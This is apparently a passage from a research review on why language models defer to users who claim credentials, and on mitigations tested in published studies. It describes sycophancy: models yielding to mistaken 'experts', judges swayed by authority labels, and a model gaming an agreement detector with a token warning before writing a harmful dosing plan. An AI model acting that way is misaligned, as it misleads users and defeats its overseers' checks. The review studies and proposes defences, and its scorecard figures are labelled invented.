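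These studies therefore test preference optimisation, but not what models learn from human preference labels. Nobody compared the answers in the Qwen3 pairs, because the developers assumed that the larger model's answer was better. OLMo 3's data and HH-RLHF differ widely on false claims, which suggests that human raters might have chosen differently. The fall in capitulation during Tülu 3's DPO stage does not show that crowdworkers' labels would have had the same effect.

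Human preferences could also have entered the pipelines indirectly. Yang and colleagues point out that frontier models wrote much of the SFT data, and that those models had already been through preference training. A model that learns during SFT to yield to a doctor may be copying behaviour that an older model learned from human labels. The GPT judges may have acquired their preferences in a similar way. Deference that appears early in a new model's training could therefore still come from preference labels collected for another model. This indirect route does not easily explain the base models' greater trust in professors, which more likely comes from ordinary text.

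The only human preferences that Yang and colleagues examined came from Reddit, where users vote on replies to other people's posts. The more popular reply scored higher on the same internal pattern of agreement than the less popular one in 52–53% of pairs. This is a very slight preference, and the result has the same limitations as their other analysis of training data.

A more direct experiment would start with a single SFT checkpoint, ideally one trained on answers that people wrote. Researchers would have human raters and an AI judge choose between the same pairs of answers, then train one copy of the checkpoint on each set of choices. They would test the checkpoint and both copies on matching messages with and without "I am a cardiologist" to measure how much the claim increases deference. If this effect grew only in the copy trained on human choices, human preference labels would be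 the likely cause. If it grew equally in both copies, the answers themselves or the training method would be more plausible explanations.

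## Can better labels and training data remove it?

### Hiding the credential

The most direct remedy is to delete claims such as "I am a cardiologist" from messages before raters read them. The title would then have no effect on their labels, provided the developer also edited or dropped answers that reveal it, such as one that opens with "As a cardiologist, you will know".

Hiding the credential from raters does not stop a reward model from learning to use it as a shortcut. In the earlier shortcut example, raters always chose the accurate answer, so hiding the credential would not change their choices. A reward model that reads the full message would still score agreement higher than disagreement by 1.39 for users with a credential, who were right 80% of the time, and by 0.41 for everyone else, who were right 60% of the time. To prevent this, the developer must hide the credential from the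 reward model too. With DPO, the developer would have to delete the sentence stating the credential from the training prompts, so the assistant would not be trained on messages from users who state a profession.

Hiding a credential from raters can also remove information they need to judge whether an answer suits the person asking. A doctor who asks how to start a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, may need target ranges for blood tests and a list of interactions. A patient who asks the same question may need a warning not to adjust the dose alone. Raters who cannot see the profession will probably prefer the answer suited to a patient in both cases. One rater could instead judge accuracy without seeing the credential, and a second rater who sees it could then choose the most suitable of the answers the first found accurate.

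### Better-informed raters

A rater who can look up ibuprofen has less reason to rely on the user's title. In the earlier example of a hard question, a rater with no idea of the answer chose the yielding answer 60% of the time for an ordinary user and 73% for a claimed expert. If the rater then checks a drug reference, and the evidence there divides the odds that the user's claim is true by 50, those figures fall to 13.2% and 14.5%. The credential effect shrinks from 13 points to about 1. Looking up the facts would help much less with a rater who yields because they think it rude to contradict a doctor.

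The experts who rejudged Chatbot Arena votes with a search engine disagreed with the original voters more often than with one another, which offers some indirect support. Knowledge and fact-checking together therefore probably change many labels, though the comparison does not separate their effects.

Independent raters would help if the author-coupling conjecture is right and people favour answers that match their own mistakes. They could also make credentials matter more, because a rater who doesn't know the subject has little else to go on.

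Developers could also ask raters to judge accuracy and writing quality separately. A rater could then credit the yielding answer for its politeness without endorsing its content. Asking for truthfulness had a similar benefit for the reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested. But a credential could still change what raters believe, just as a trusted name changed how students judged an article's reasoning in Hovland and Weiss's experiment.

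### Finding and reweighting suspicious pairs

A developer who has already collected labels can search them for bias. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe one method in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. It starts from a small set of trusted comparisons and estimates how each training pair affects the reward model's ability to predict them:

influence of a pair = −(∇L)ᵀ H⁻¹ (∇ℓ)

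Here ℓ is the reward model's loss (its prediction error) on the pair, and L is its loss on the trusted set. Each ∇ is the direction in which the corresponding loss rises fastest, and H describes the curvature of the loss over all the training data. A positive influence means that giving the pair slightly more weight would make the model worse at predicting the trusted labels.

To test the method, Min and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and flipped about 4% of the labels to favour sycophantic answers. With only 171 trusted comparisons, the method found the flipped labels more reliably than GPT-4o or standard outlier detection. They also ran it on original HH-RLHF labels, and people who checked 100 of the flagged pairs judged 47 mislabelled. This 47% is not an estimate for the whole dataset, because the method had picked out those pairs as suspicious.

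A developer could apply the same method to credentials by building the trusted set from examples in which a mistaken user states one. The method might find nothing useful if the behaviour does not come from a small group of pairs, as seemed to be the case for capitulation in the work of Blank and colleagues. Min and colleagues also used influence scores to bring a non-expert's labelling strategy closer to an expert's, but they simulated both labellers.

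Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking whether users' claims in preference data are valid, then reweighting the data rather than removing pairs, so that pressure to agree does not build up where users need correction. They did not train a model on reweighted data, but the shortcut example shows how reweighting could work. Among 100 pairs from users with credentials, the user is right in 80 and wrong in 20. If each of the 20 counts four times, the two groups have equal weight, and the reward model's lead for agreement falls from 1.39 to zero. Reweighting loses some precision, because 100 pairs weighted this way carry about as much information as 64 equally weighted ones.

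The developer must know which users are wrong, though, and at this scale must rely on a language model to identify them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a grader to judge whether answers agreed inappropriately, and it matched the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 examples. If a grader sorted users into right and wrong with the same accuracy, about a quarter of those it classed as wrong would be right, and reweighting would cut the lead only to about 0.48.

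Reweighting also cannot repair labels that favour agreement with mistaken users. A model trained only on HH-RLHF pairs in which just one answer wrongly agrees with the user would still learn to give that answer a lead of about 0.32, so someone would have to relabel those pairs.

### The same pair with and without the title

A developer can make the credential itself uninformative by copying a labelled pair, adding or removing the title, and keeping the label.

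| Version | User's message | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the title | Ibuprofen is the best painkiller for patients with heart failure. Please draft a dosing plan. | Explains that ibuprofen can worsen heart failure and suggests paracetamol | Drafts the ibuprofen plan |
| With the title | I am a cardiologist. Ibuprofen is the best painkiller for patients with heart failure. Please draft a dosing plan. | The same explanation | The same plan |

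In other pairs, the user should be right and the agreeing answer should be preferred in both versions, or the model may learn to contradict everyone. The label should stay fixed only where the truth of the claim decides which answer is better. For the question about warfarin, changing the user's profession could properly change the label.

Suppose 10% of users in the shortcut example state a credential, and the developer adds a swapped copy of every pair. Users with and without a credential are then both right 62% of the time. The reward model's lead for agreement becomes 0.49 for both groups, down from 1.39 for users with a credential and up from 0.41 for users without one. Swapping removes the credential's advantage but leaves the general lead for agreement, which reweighting could reduce.

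No published work seems to train on credential-swapped pairs. The nearest is probably *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, in which Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to respond to a question the same way with and without an irrelevant cue. The cue was a stated preference for a wrong option, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" One method recorded the model's own answer to the plain question, then used supervised fine-tuning to teach it to give that answer when the cue was present. Another trained the model to have matching internal activity on the two prompts.

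Both methods reduced sycophancy without lowering accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, matching the internal activity raised how often the model resisted the user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 64% of questions. Irpan and colleagues also tried DPO, with the answer to the plain question as preferred and the answer to the question with the cue as rejected. This worked extremely well on Gemma 2 2B but was the least effective method on the much larger Gemini 2.5 Flash.

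Replacing the stated preference with "I am a cardiologist, and I think the answer is A" would be a small change to the data, but it would teach the model to ignore cardiologists completely, even when it has little idea of the answer and should consider their opinion. Irpan and colleagues warn that their models might learn to ignore too much information, although they found little sign of this. Training only on questions the model can answer confidently would reduce the risk.

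Reward models can also learn to ignore irrelevant features. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes pairing two answers with an unrelated question and labelling them a tie, so that a feature such as bullet points is rewarded only when the answer is relevant. These examples concern features of the answer. A tie would be the wrong label for the two answers about ibuprofen, because the correction is better whoever is asking.

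### Synthetic professors

The best-known synthetic training data against sycophancy consist entirely of messages from supposed professors. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, such as that a film review was positive. A template introduced the user as a professor with a PhD in linguistics who agreed or disagreed with the claim. The correct response depended only on whether the claim was true.

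They fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models on these examples, mixed with ordinary instruction data. On questions of opinion, the models sided with the user 4.7% to 10.0% less often. On absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446, which a professor of mathematics endorsed, the larger models went from mostly agreeing to almost always disagreeing. The smallest model instead came to agree with every wrong sum.

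The training worked only when Wei and colleagues first removed claims that the model misjudged when the prompt left out the user's opinion. If a model can't classify a claim as true or false, examples using that claim in effect train it to agree or disagree at random. Without the filter, the 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically on the sums.

In these data, a professor is as likely to endorse a false claim as a true one, so the professor's opinion is not evidence and should never change the answer. Learning to ignore it does no harm on a sum the model can do, but would be a bad lesson to apply when a real cardiologist gives an opinion on a question the model finds hard. The template always included the title, so the results do not show whether the models became less responsive to professors in particular or to users in general. Wei and colleagues did not test whether the models would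 still agree with a professor who was right, because the models could not reliably recognise correct sums even without an opinion in the prompt.

Later work shows that this omission matters. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports a test on 1,000 questions that models had first answered incorrectly. The user then gave the right answer but admitted to being unsure. Models trained with SFT on anti-sycophancy data accepted only 27–47% of these corrections. Some of the refusals are defensible, since an unsure user's answer is weak evidence, but a model that had learned to recognise correct answers should have accepted more.

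### Training models to resist and to accept

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) tried to teach models both to resist and to accept persuasion. They had two small models debate trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, one model tried to persuade the other by using logic, appealing to emotion or establishing its credibility, and the other had instructions to accept or resist. The researchers generated several replies at each point, which produced a tree of conversations.

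Each reply scored a point if it gave the right answer, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it. A reply that resisted a false claim therefore scored well if it led to correct answers later. The researchers paired competing replies by score, kept equal numbers of resisting and accepting examples, and trained models on them with SFT and then DPO. They also trained versions on only one kind of example.

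The table gives the results on new conversations. In half of them, the model should have kept a correct answer, and in the other half it should have accepted a correction.

| Model | Training | Kept a correct answer | Accepted a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 27% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Resist only | 55% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Accept only | 28% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | 62% | 60% |
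| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 55% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Resist only | 51% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Accept only | 42% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Both | 80% | 69% |

Training only to resist made both Llama models nearly impossible to correct. It also did not help the larger one keep its correct answers, probably because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer at all. Training on examples of both resisting and accepting correction made both Llama models better at keeping correct answers and at accepting corrections. In a third model, Mistral 7B, it raised the share of correct answers kept from 25% to 53% but lowered acceptance of corrections from 66% to 59%.

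Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then found that they could predict with about 96% accuracy whether the balanced 8B model would change its answer, using only the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and the proposed one. The other speaker's apparent confidence had no significant effect. This is roughly what one would want from a model facing a self-described cardiologist, but sounding confident is different from claiming a credential. Their separate test of resistance to misinformation used only logical arguments, so it does not show how the models handled appeals to credibility.

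Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) reported less encouraging results in a more recent paper, *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They used DPO on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One training set taught a model to keep a correct answer when a user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" A second taught it to correct a wrong answer after reading a note with real evidence, and a third combined the two.

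On a fact-checking dataset, the first kind of training made Llama 3.1 8B yield to pressure 33 percentage points less often, but it also made the model correct its mistakes 54 points less often when shown the evidence. Combined training reduced its yielding by 26 points and increased its corrections by 1 point. However, in seven of the 16 pairings of a model with a dataset, combined training did not improve both behaviours. Qwen3 8B, which rarely yielded to begin with, yielded more on all four datasets after training meant to make it yield less.

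In the same experiment, before any of this training, the models corrected their mistakes 7 to 15 points less often when the evidence began with "I think" than when the same evidence appeared as a reference note. The models were already discounting good evidence because a user offered it, and they might do the same to a real expert. Ma and colleagues did not vary the user's expertise, so a credential might reduce this discount or make no difference.

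Some of the conflict between resisting bad changes to an answer and accepting good ones may come from making models answer too briefly. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), models that cannot finish reasoning seem to have a single tendency to change their answers, so suppressing bad changes also suppresses good ones. When models have room to reason, the two kinds of change become separable, and self-correction becomes the larger effect.

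The mix of examples also affects what a model learns about the people who challenge it. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used equal numbers of good and bad challenges. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a study of models that process speech, used three examples of resisting a misleading user for every one of accepting a correction. A model trained on that mix could learn that challengers are right only a quarter of the time. For credentials, a developer could make experts in the training data right more often than other users, by a realistic margin, and include enough confident experts who are wrong.

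### AI judges and author labels

A language model that replaces human raters may have its own bias towards authority. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o 100 pairs of answers to questions from a Reddit forum. They told it that one answer came from an expert and the other from an unknown source, then swapped these labels without changing the answers. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when that answer was labelled as the expert's, and 44% of the time when the second answer was.

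The answer with the expert label won 59% of the time, averaged over the two positions. If these choices were training labels, the best-fitting reward model would give an answer about 0.36 more reward for having the label. With only 100 pairs, the exact size of this effect is uncertain. GPT-4o's explanations never mentioned the label, only qualities such as clarity and completeness.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. Labelling one author "educated" and the other "uneducated" shifted choices by up to 51 points on factual questions and 74 on creative writing. The labels rarely appeared in most judges' explanations, but on factual questions they appeared in 58% of Gemma 3 27B's and 76% of Qwen3 235B's. A developer who read the explanations would have noticed the problem only in those two judges.

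These experiments show that judges respond to claims of authority, but they do not measure the credential effect, because they label an answer's author rather than the user. An expert label gives the judge a reason to trust one of the answers, and that could just as easily be the answer that corrects the cardiologist. A user's credential appears in the prompt that both answers share, so it can affect the choice only if the judge thinks an answer to an expert should yield more. In ordinary preference data, the answers come from models and carry no author label.

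The developer could measure it by adding or removing the user's title and leaving both answers unchanged. The earlier design for detecting a 6-point effect needed about 2,140 labels, which an AI judge could supply for about $20, at less than a cent each.

Fake citations are a more realistic problem, because models do write them. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) added an invented source to one of two answers and checked whether six judges changed their choices. ChatGPT kept its original choice in 66% of cases and Claude 3.5 in 87%, compared with 91% and 92% when the answers were unchanged, so the citation had a large effect on ChatGPT and a small one on Claude. If an answer that yields to the cardiologist cites an imaginary textbook, a judge like ChatGPT may prefer it. Ye and colleagues suggest telling judges to disregard who wrote the answer. Telling them to disregard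 who the user is as well would have the same drawback as hiding the credential from raters.

### What the rubric rewards

An AI judge also needs a rubric, a written description of what counts as a good answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that a rubric can encourage agreement even when it looks harmless. From 3,602 values, they chose 20 that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus then wrote two rubrics for each value, one emphasising it and one favouring its opposite.

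Some of the rubrics rewarded sycophancy, although the request for them did not mention it. The social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The user-centricity rubric rewarded answers that "treat the user as the authority on their own situation". That is sensible for feelings and preferences, but a judge might extend it to a doctor's claims about drugs.

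The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B with each rubric. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that generates several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. After 1,000 steps, models trained on the emphasised values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for their counterparts, a gap of 2.95 points. The gap was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The overall gap had grown from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500, so training beyond 1,000 steps might have widened it further.

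A model trained with a neutral rubric scored 37.89%, so emphasising the values raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points and rewarding their opposites lowered it by about 1. The researchers deliberately looked for values that would cause trouble, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The experiment shows that a rubric can teach excessive agreement without any human preference for it, but not how often this happens in practice. It also did not vary users' credentials, so it does not show whether a rubric that increases agreement with everyone widens the gap between cardiologists and other users.

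## Can a corrected reward remove it without making models ignore real experts?

A developer can also leave the preference labels alone and correct the reward learned from them. If answers that agree with the user score too highly when the user is wrong, the simplest correction is to subtract a penalty from their scores. But a model trained this way may learn to resist users in general, including a cardiologist who is right.

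### A penalty for agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues work out how much to subtract. On prompts where the user is wrong, they replace the reward r with

corrected reward = r − λA

Here A is 1 for an answer that agrees with the user and 0 for one that corrects the user, and λ is the size of the penalty. The reward on all other prompts stays the same. The aim is to find the smallest change to ordinary RLHF that keeps training from making agreement more common than it was in the starting model.

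Ordinary training, as explained earlier, multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, where m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over the starting model's agreeing answers and m₀ the average over its corrections. The penalty shrinks the weight of every agreeing answer by a factor of exp(−βλ), so the odds stay where they started if exp(−βλ) × m₁ = m₀. Solving for λ gives

λ = (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already makes agreement rarer, and λ is zero.

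The penalty lowers the probability of every agreeing answer by the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change. The same is true of the corrections, so a preference for clear or tactful writing survives within each group. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that meet their requirement, the one trained with this penalty is closest to the model that ordinary RLHF would have produced.

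With only one agreeing answer and one correction, β cancels out and λ is the difference between their rewards. If raters choose the cardiologist's dosing plan over the correction 58% of the time, λ is ln(58/42), or about 0.32. Training at β = 5 would raise the probability of the dosing plan from 20% to 56% without the penalty, but leave it at 20% with the penalty.

When there are more answers, λ depends on β, and the average rewards can be misleading. In the earlier example that mixed mild and dangerous agreeing answers, the reward tilt was −0.09, which suggests no penalty is needed, but the formula gives a penalty of 0.38 at β = 5.

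### What the penalty leaves in place

Calculating λ separately for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single λ for all prompts where the user is wrong. This keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, but the model can still defer much more to users who claim a credential. Suppose 2% of mistaken users claim one, and deference wins 64% of comparisons for them and 58% for the rest. If the starting model defers to 20% of both groups and β is 5, the single penalty is about 0.33. After training, the model defers to 46% of claimed experts and 19.5% of other users. The average is still 20%, so a developer who checked only the average would think the correction had worked.

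The penalty can also be zero when training creates a credential gap. In the earlier example where the labels discouraged deference to everyone, the trained model still deferred to 3% of ordinary users and 10% of claimed experts. Agreement never rose above its starting level, so the formula gives no penalty.

The penalty also doesn't remove deference that the starting model already had. If a model yields to 40% of mistaken experts and 20% of other mistaken users after SFT, a separate λ for each prompt would leave both rates unchanged. This is a serious limitation, because most of the agreement with users' opinions that Yang and colleagues measured was already present after SFT. A developer could choose a larger penalty. In the two-answer example, adding 0.31 to the penalty would reduce deference from 20% to 5%. But the theorem gives no reason to prefer 5% to any other target.

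The developer also needs to detect when a user's claim is false and when the model agrees with it. False claims are easy to detect in training prompts built from known misconceptions. In ordinary conversations, a human or automated grader must judge whether the user is right. If the grader mistakes a cardiologist's true claim for a false one, the penalty will push the model away from the correct answer.

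Detecting agreement is hard because an answer can support a claim through what it leaves out. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model as a judge, a small trained classifier or a probe, and they warn that optimisation may exploit any detector's errors. A model might learn to open with a mild warning about ibuprofen, which the detector counts as a correction, and then write the dosing plan anyway. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, so its effect on a model's other behaviour is unknown.

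### A penalty read from the reward model's activity

In an earlier experiment, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tried a similar penalty, described in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on a reward model as it processed an answer. The probe returned a sycophancy score, positive for sycophantic answers and negative for others, which they multiplied by λ and subtracted from the reward.

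They trained the probe on about 400 labelled examples. Some were about opinions on language research, and a probe trained on these alone learned to treat all agreement as sycophantic. To prevent this, they added film reviews that a user had classed as positive or negative, and labelled an answer sycophantic only if it agreed with a user who was wrong. The other examples were open-ended questions and comments on poems. The best probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly. It also gave higher scores to sycophantic answers on political questions it had not seen.

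In Papadatos and Freedman's film-review example, the user is a professor with a PhD in linguistics, so at least some of the probe's inputs mentioned credentials. But they did not compare the same messages with and without credentials, so the probe's scores may or may not depend on a user's title.

They chose λ so that the penalty typically varied 75% as much as the reward between answers to the same prompt. They then asked an open model, OpenChat-3.5, for up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems and kept the comment with the highest reward. The user said "I really like the poem", said they disliked it, or gave no opinion. The researchers measured sycophancy as how often the comment became more positive when the user liked the poem, minus how often it became more positive when the user disliked it.

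With UltraRM, a reward model trained on both human and synthetic preferences, choosing from more comments increased sycophancy without the penalty but reduced it once the penalty was added. A second reward model, Starling-RM, reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, and the penalty made the reduction larger.

This result shows that a reward model's internal activity contains enough information to reduce one kind of flattery. It provides little evidence about how a corrected reward would treat experts, because a user's opinion of a poem can't be correct or incorrect. A corrected reward that ignored users' opinions completely would have scored perfectly on this test. Papadatos and Freedman also only selected among finished answers, and they acknowledge that probes can be brittle. In reinforcement learning, a model has far more opportunity to find answers that the probe scores wrongly.

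### Removing agreement from reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, checked what happens when the user is right as well. They tested five public reward models on multiple-choice questions and added a message such as "I think the answer is B". To find a direction for agreement, they averaged each reward model's internal activity over answers that agreed with the user, did the same for answers that disagreed, and took the difference. They then removed this direction:

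h_new = h − (p · h)p

Here h is the list of numbers that represents an answer inside the reward model, and p is the agreement direction, scaled to length 1. The product p · h measures the component of h along p. After the subtraction, the reward can no longer depend on that component.

The table averages their published results over four sets of questions. The middle columns show how often the reward model gave the highest score to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without a hint. The last two columns show how often it accepted the user's correct answer on questions it had answered wrongly.

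| Reward model | Gave way to a wrong user, before | After | Accepted a right user, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3% | 64.4% | 43.5% | 29.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6% | 34.8% | 47.3% | 25.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8% | 18.3% | 43.6% | 25.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9% | 50.1% | 81.8% | 28.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3% | 24.5% | 39.2% | 26.5% |

In all five reward models, removing the direction reduced acceptance of users who were right by more percentage points than it reduced yielding to users who were wrong. Afterwards, the models accepted the user's correct answer only 26–29% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

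Some individual results contradict the averages. On arithmetic questions, the AllenAI model yielded to wrong users more often after the change (89%, up from 76%) and accepted correct users' answers less often (28%, down from 96%). On MMLU, two of the reward models became slightly more likely to side with the user, whether or not the user was right.

The method works for simpler biases. Before correction, the AllenAI model preferred a long correct answer to a wrong one only 56% of the time. Removing a direction for length raised this to 76% without making the model worse at recognising short correct answers.

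Fein and colleagues found a likely reason for the difference. They trained a simple classifier on the reward models' internal activity to distinguish agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one. It scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Similar classifiers for length scored between 0.84 and 1.00. The reward models evidently represent agreement, but they have no single clear direction for mistaken agreement. Removing the one direction they have for agreement therefore removes good agreement along with bad.

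The researchers made this more likely by building the direction from a contrast between agreement and disagreement, regardless of who was right. Labels like those of Papadatos and Freedman, which count only agreement with a wrong user, might give a better direction, but the classifier's poor scores suggest that the improvement would be limited. None of the users in these prompts claimed a credential.

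### Separate rewards for resisting pressure and following evidence

Training can reward a model for using evidence as well as for resisting users. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) tried this with claims of authority in *Pressure, What Pressure?* For each of 800 questions, they wrote one passage of evidence for a position and another against it. They recorded how a model answered with each passage alone, then added a user who claimed authority and always asserted that position.

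The main parts of their reward favour the answer the model gave to the same passage without the user's input. The model must therefore contradict the user when the passage opposes them and agree when it supports them, so it can't earn a high reward by always disagreeing. Another part penalises vague hedging and support for the user's position.

Training began with supervised fine-tuning on the answers given without pressure, followed by reinforcement learning. Under the strongest claim of authority, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that kept their original position rose from 95% to 97% on factual questions and from 89% to 95% on questions of opinion. The training also helped when a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer and claimed no authority. Five models followed such suggestions 69–80% of the time before training and 53–64% afterward.

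The first pair of results is less independent than the second, because the same language model that supplied the training rewards also judged whether answers kept their position. The broad pattern is also more trustworthy than the exact figures, because the published scores contain an error. One measure of how well a model separates the two passages is an average of probabilities, which cannot be negative, but the paper reports it as −0.78 after SFT.

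A deeper problem is that Mohsin and colleagues count a claimed credential as pressure. They treat a user's explanation of how a drug acts in the body as evidence, but they treat "As a doctor, you should agree with me" as pressure, and their standard requires the model to answer exactly as if the user had not written it. Under the Bayesian standard, an unverified credential deserves some weight, and it can rightly determine the answer when the model finds the question hard.

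Their approach is easiest to defend when the prompt contains good evidence, because an expert's title then adds little. Every training prompt included a passage of evidence. They did not test cases where a real expert is right but offers no evidence and the model is unsure. A model trained to ignore titles would probably ignore the expert in those cases too.

### Why resisting users may mean resisting everyone

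To explain these failures, Shapira and colleagues argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that yielding to a mistaken user is one case of a broader, mostly useful behaviour, in which a model revises its answers using whatever information is in the prompt. If so, a correction aimed at users may also weaken the model's response to textbooks, search tools and experts.

They tested two GPT-5.6 models (Terra and Luna), Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on difficult multiple-choice questions. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim that a wrong option was right. To make the claim plausible, they chose the wrong option that another model had rated most likely.

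The models followed a claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than from the user, though they followed the user somewhat more often than a neutral third party. They were more likely to follow a source when its stated accuracy was higher, and particularly likely to follow the result of a lookup tool. Most models followed an answer nearly as often when a user merely reported that a tool had returned it. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's option.

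If models agree with users in order to please them, they should agree less when the user can't see the answer. The researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would, and in both cases that the score depended only on accuracy. The user's false claim had about the same influence either way, even though separate checks showed that the models understood who would see the answer. This is evidence against deliberate flattery during the conversation. Preference labels may still have played a part, since training could have taught models to give users' claims too much weight in every setting.

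In two small open models, the researchers estimated how much each weight w contributed to 512 examples of yielding to users. They used −w × ∂ℓ/∂w, which approximates how much the model's loss ℓ on the yielding answer would rise if w were set to zero. They protected weights that mattered for ordinary questions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, about one in ten million. The models then deferred less to users, but also less to reliable sources. Their scores on general tests barely changed, and they could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt, so the damage was fairly specific to claims about the answer.

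Repeating the original search with different examples found 70–85% of the same weights, while the search based on reliable sources found only about a third of them. The two behaviours therefore share some weights but probably not all, so a more selective correction may be possible.

Ma and colleagues found a similar overlap between the components that lead a model to yield to unsupported pressure and those that lead it to accept evidence. When they removed the shared part of the two directions before steering, the steering became somewhat more selective, but only in some models.

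### How strong the objection is

The comparison between models suggests that a model that yields less to asserted authority may also ignore real experts much more often. On half of the test questions, the model had first answered wrongly and the added claim gave the correct answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the same position came from a credible source, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

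These averages combine cases where the claim was right with cases where it was wrong. A model that used its own knowledge well, accepting 50% of correct claims and 4% of false ones, would average 27%. So would a model that resisted claims whether or not they were correct, accepting 27% of both. A model that is more certain of its answers will also resist every source more, regardless of what it learned about users in training.

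The tests of mitigations avoid this second problem because they compare a model with itself. The researchers used system prompts to tell models to resist users' mistaken claims, and they also altered the open models' internal activity. The prompts mentioned only users, yet models became less willing to accept claims from credible sources too. The correlation between the reductions in the two behaviours was 0.87 in the commercial models and 0.90 in the open ones. Mitigations with a larger effect on one behaviour therefore tended to have a larger effect on the other, though the two effects were not necessarily equal in size.

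None of these mitigations trained a model to tell good reasons from bad ones, and training can improve on them. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained three models on balanced examples of resisting and accepting persuasion, and two improved at both. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, models trained by reinforcement learning to reason about such cases accepted 65–80% of users' correct but hesitant suggestions, far more than models trained by SFT.

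Even a selective method depends on detecting when the model is wrong. *Room to Reconsider* reports an experiment that altered the internal activity of Qwen3-4B to make it keep its answers. The change cut yielding from 6.1% to 0% when the model had been right, but it also cut corrections from 13.8% to 1.5% when the model had been wrong. Applying the change only when a fairly good classifier predicted that the answer was right improved accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. Perfect predictions would have improved accuracy by 6.9 points.

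### A scorecard for any fix

A test of a fix should therefore include both users who are right and users who are wrong. Each kind of user should appear with and without a credential, and with and without evidence, which makes eight conditions. The wrong users' evidence should have a flaw that the model can detect, such as a study of ibuprofen in healthy people, while the right users' evidence should be sound, such as the warning on the drug's label.

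The table gives invented results for a model before any fix and after each of two fixes. Each figure is the share of conversations in which the model ends up giving the user's answer. Wrong users challenge a correct first answer from the model, and right users challenge an incorrect one.

| User | Credential | Evidence | Before | Stubborn fix | Selective fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | No | None | 30% | 2% | 4% |
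| Wrong | Yes | None | 45% | 2% | 7% |
| Wrong | No | Flawed | 50% | 3% | 8% |
| Wrong | Yes | Flawed | 60% | 3% | 10% |
| Right | No | None | 60% | 4% | 30% |
| Right | Yes | None | 75% | 4% | 45% |
| Right | No | Sound | 90% | 8% | 85% |
| Right | Yes | Sound | 95% | 8% | 90% |

When a real cardiologist corrects a mistake and cites the drug's label, the model trained with the stubborn fix accepts the correction only 8% of the time. A test that included only users who are wrong would miss this failure, and the stubborn fix would score best on it. That fix cuts the average rate of yielding from 46% to 2.5%, while the selective fix cuts it to about 7%. It also appears to remove the credential effect, since the model treats claimed experts and everyone else alike.

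A simple formula from *Room to Reconsider* combines the two halves of the table:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

Here, *a* is the share of answers that were right before the user objected, *c* is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and *k* is the share of right answers that it abandons. Suppose *a* is 80% and the conditions within each half are equally common. Accuracy after the user objects is then 59% without a fix, 79.2% with the stubborn fix and 86.7% with the selective one. A model that never changed an answer would score 80%, slightly better than the stubborn fix.

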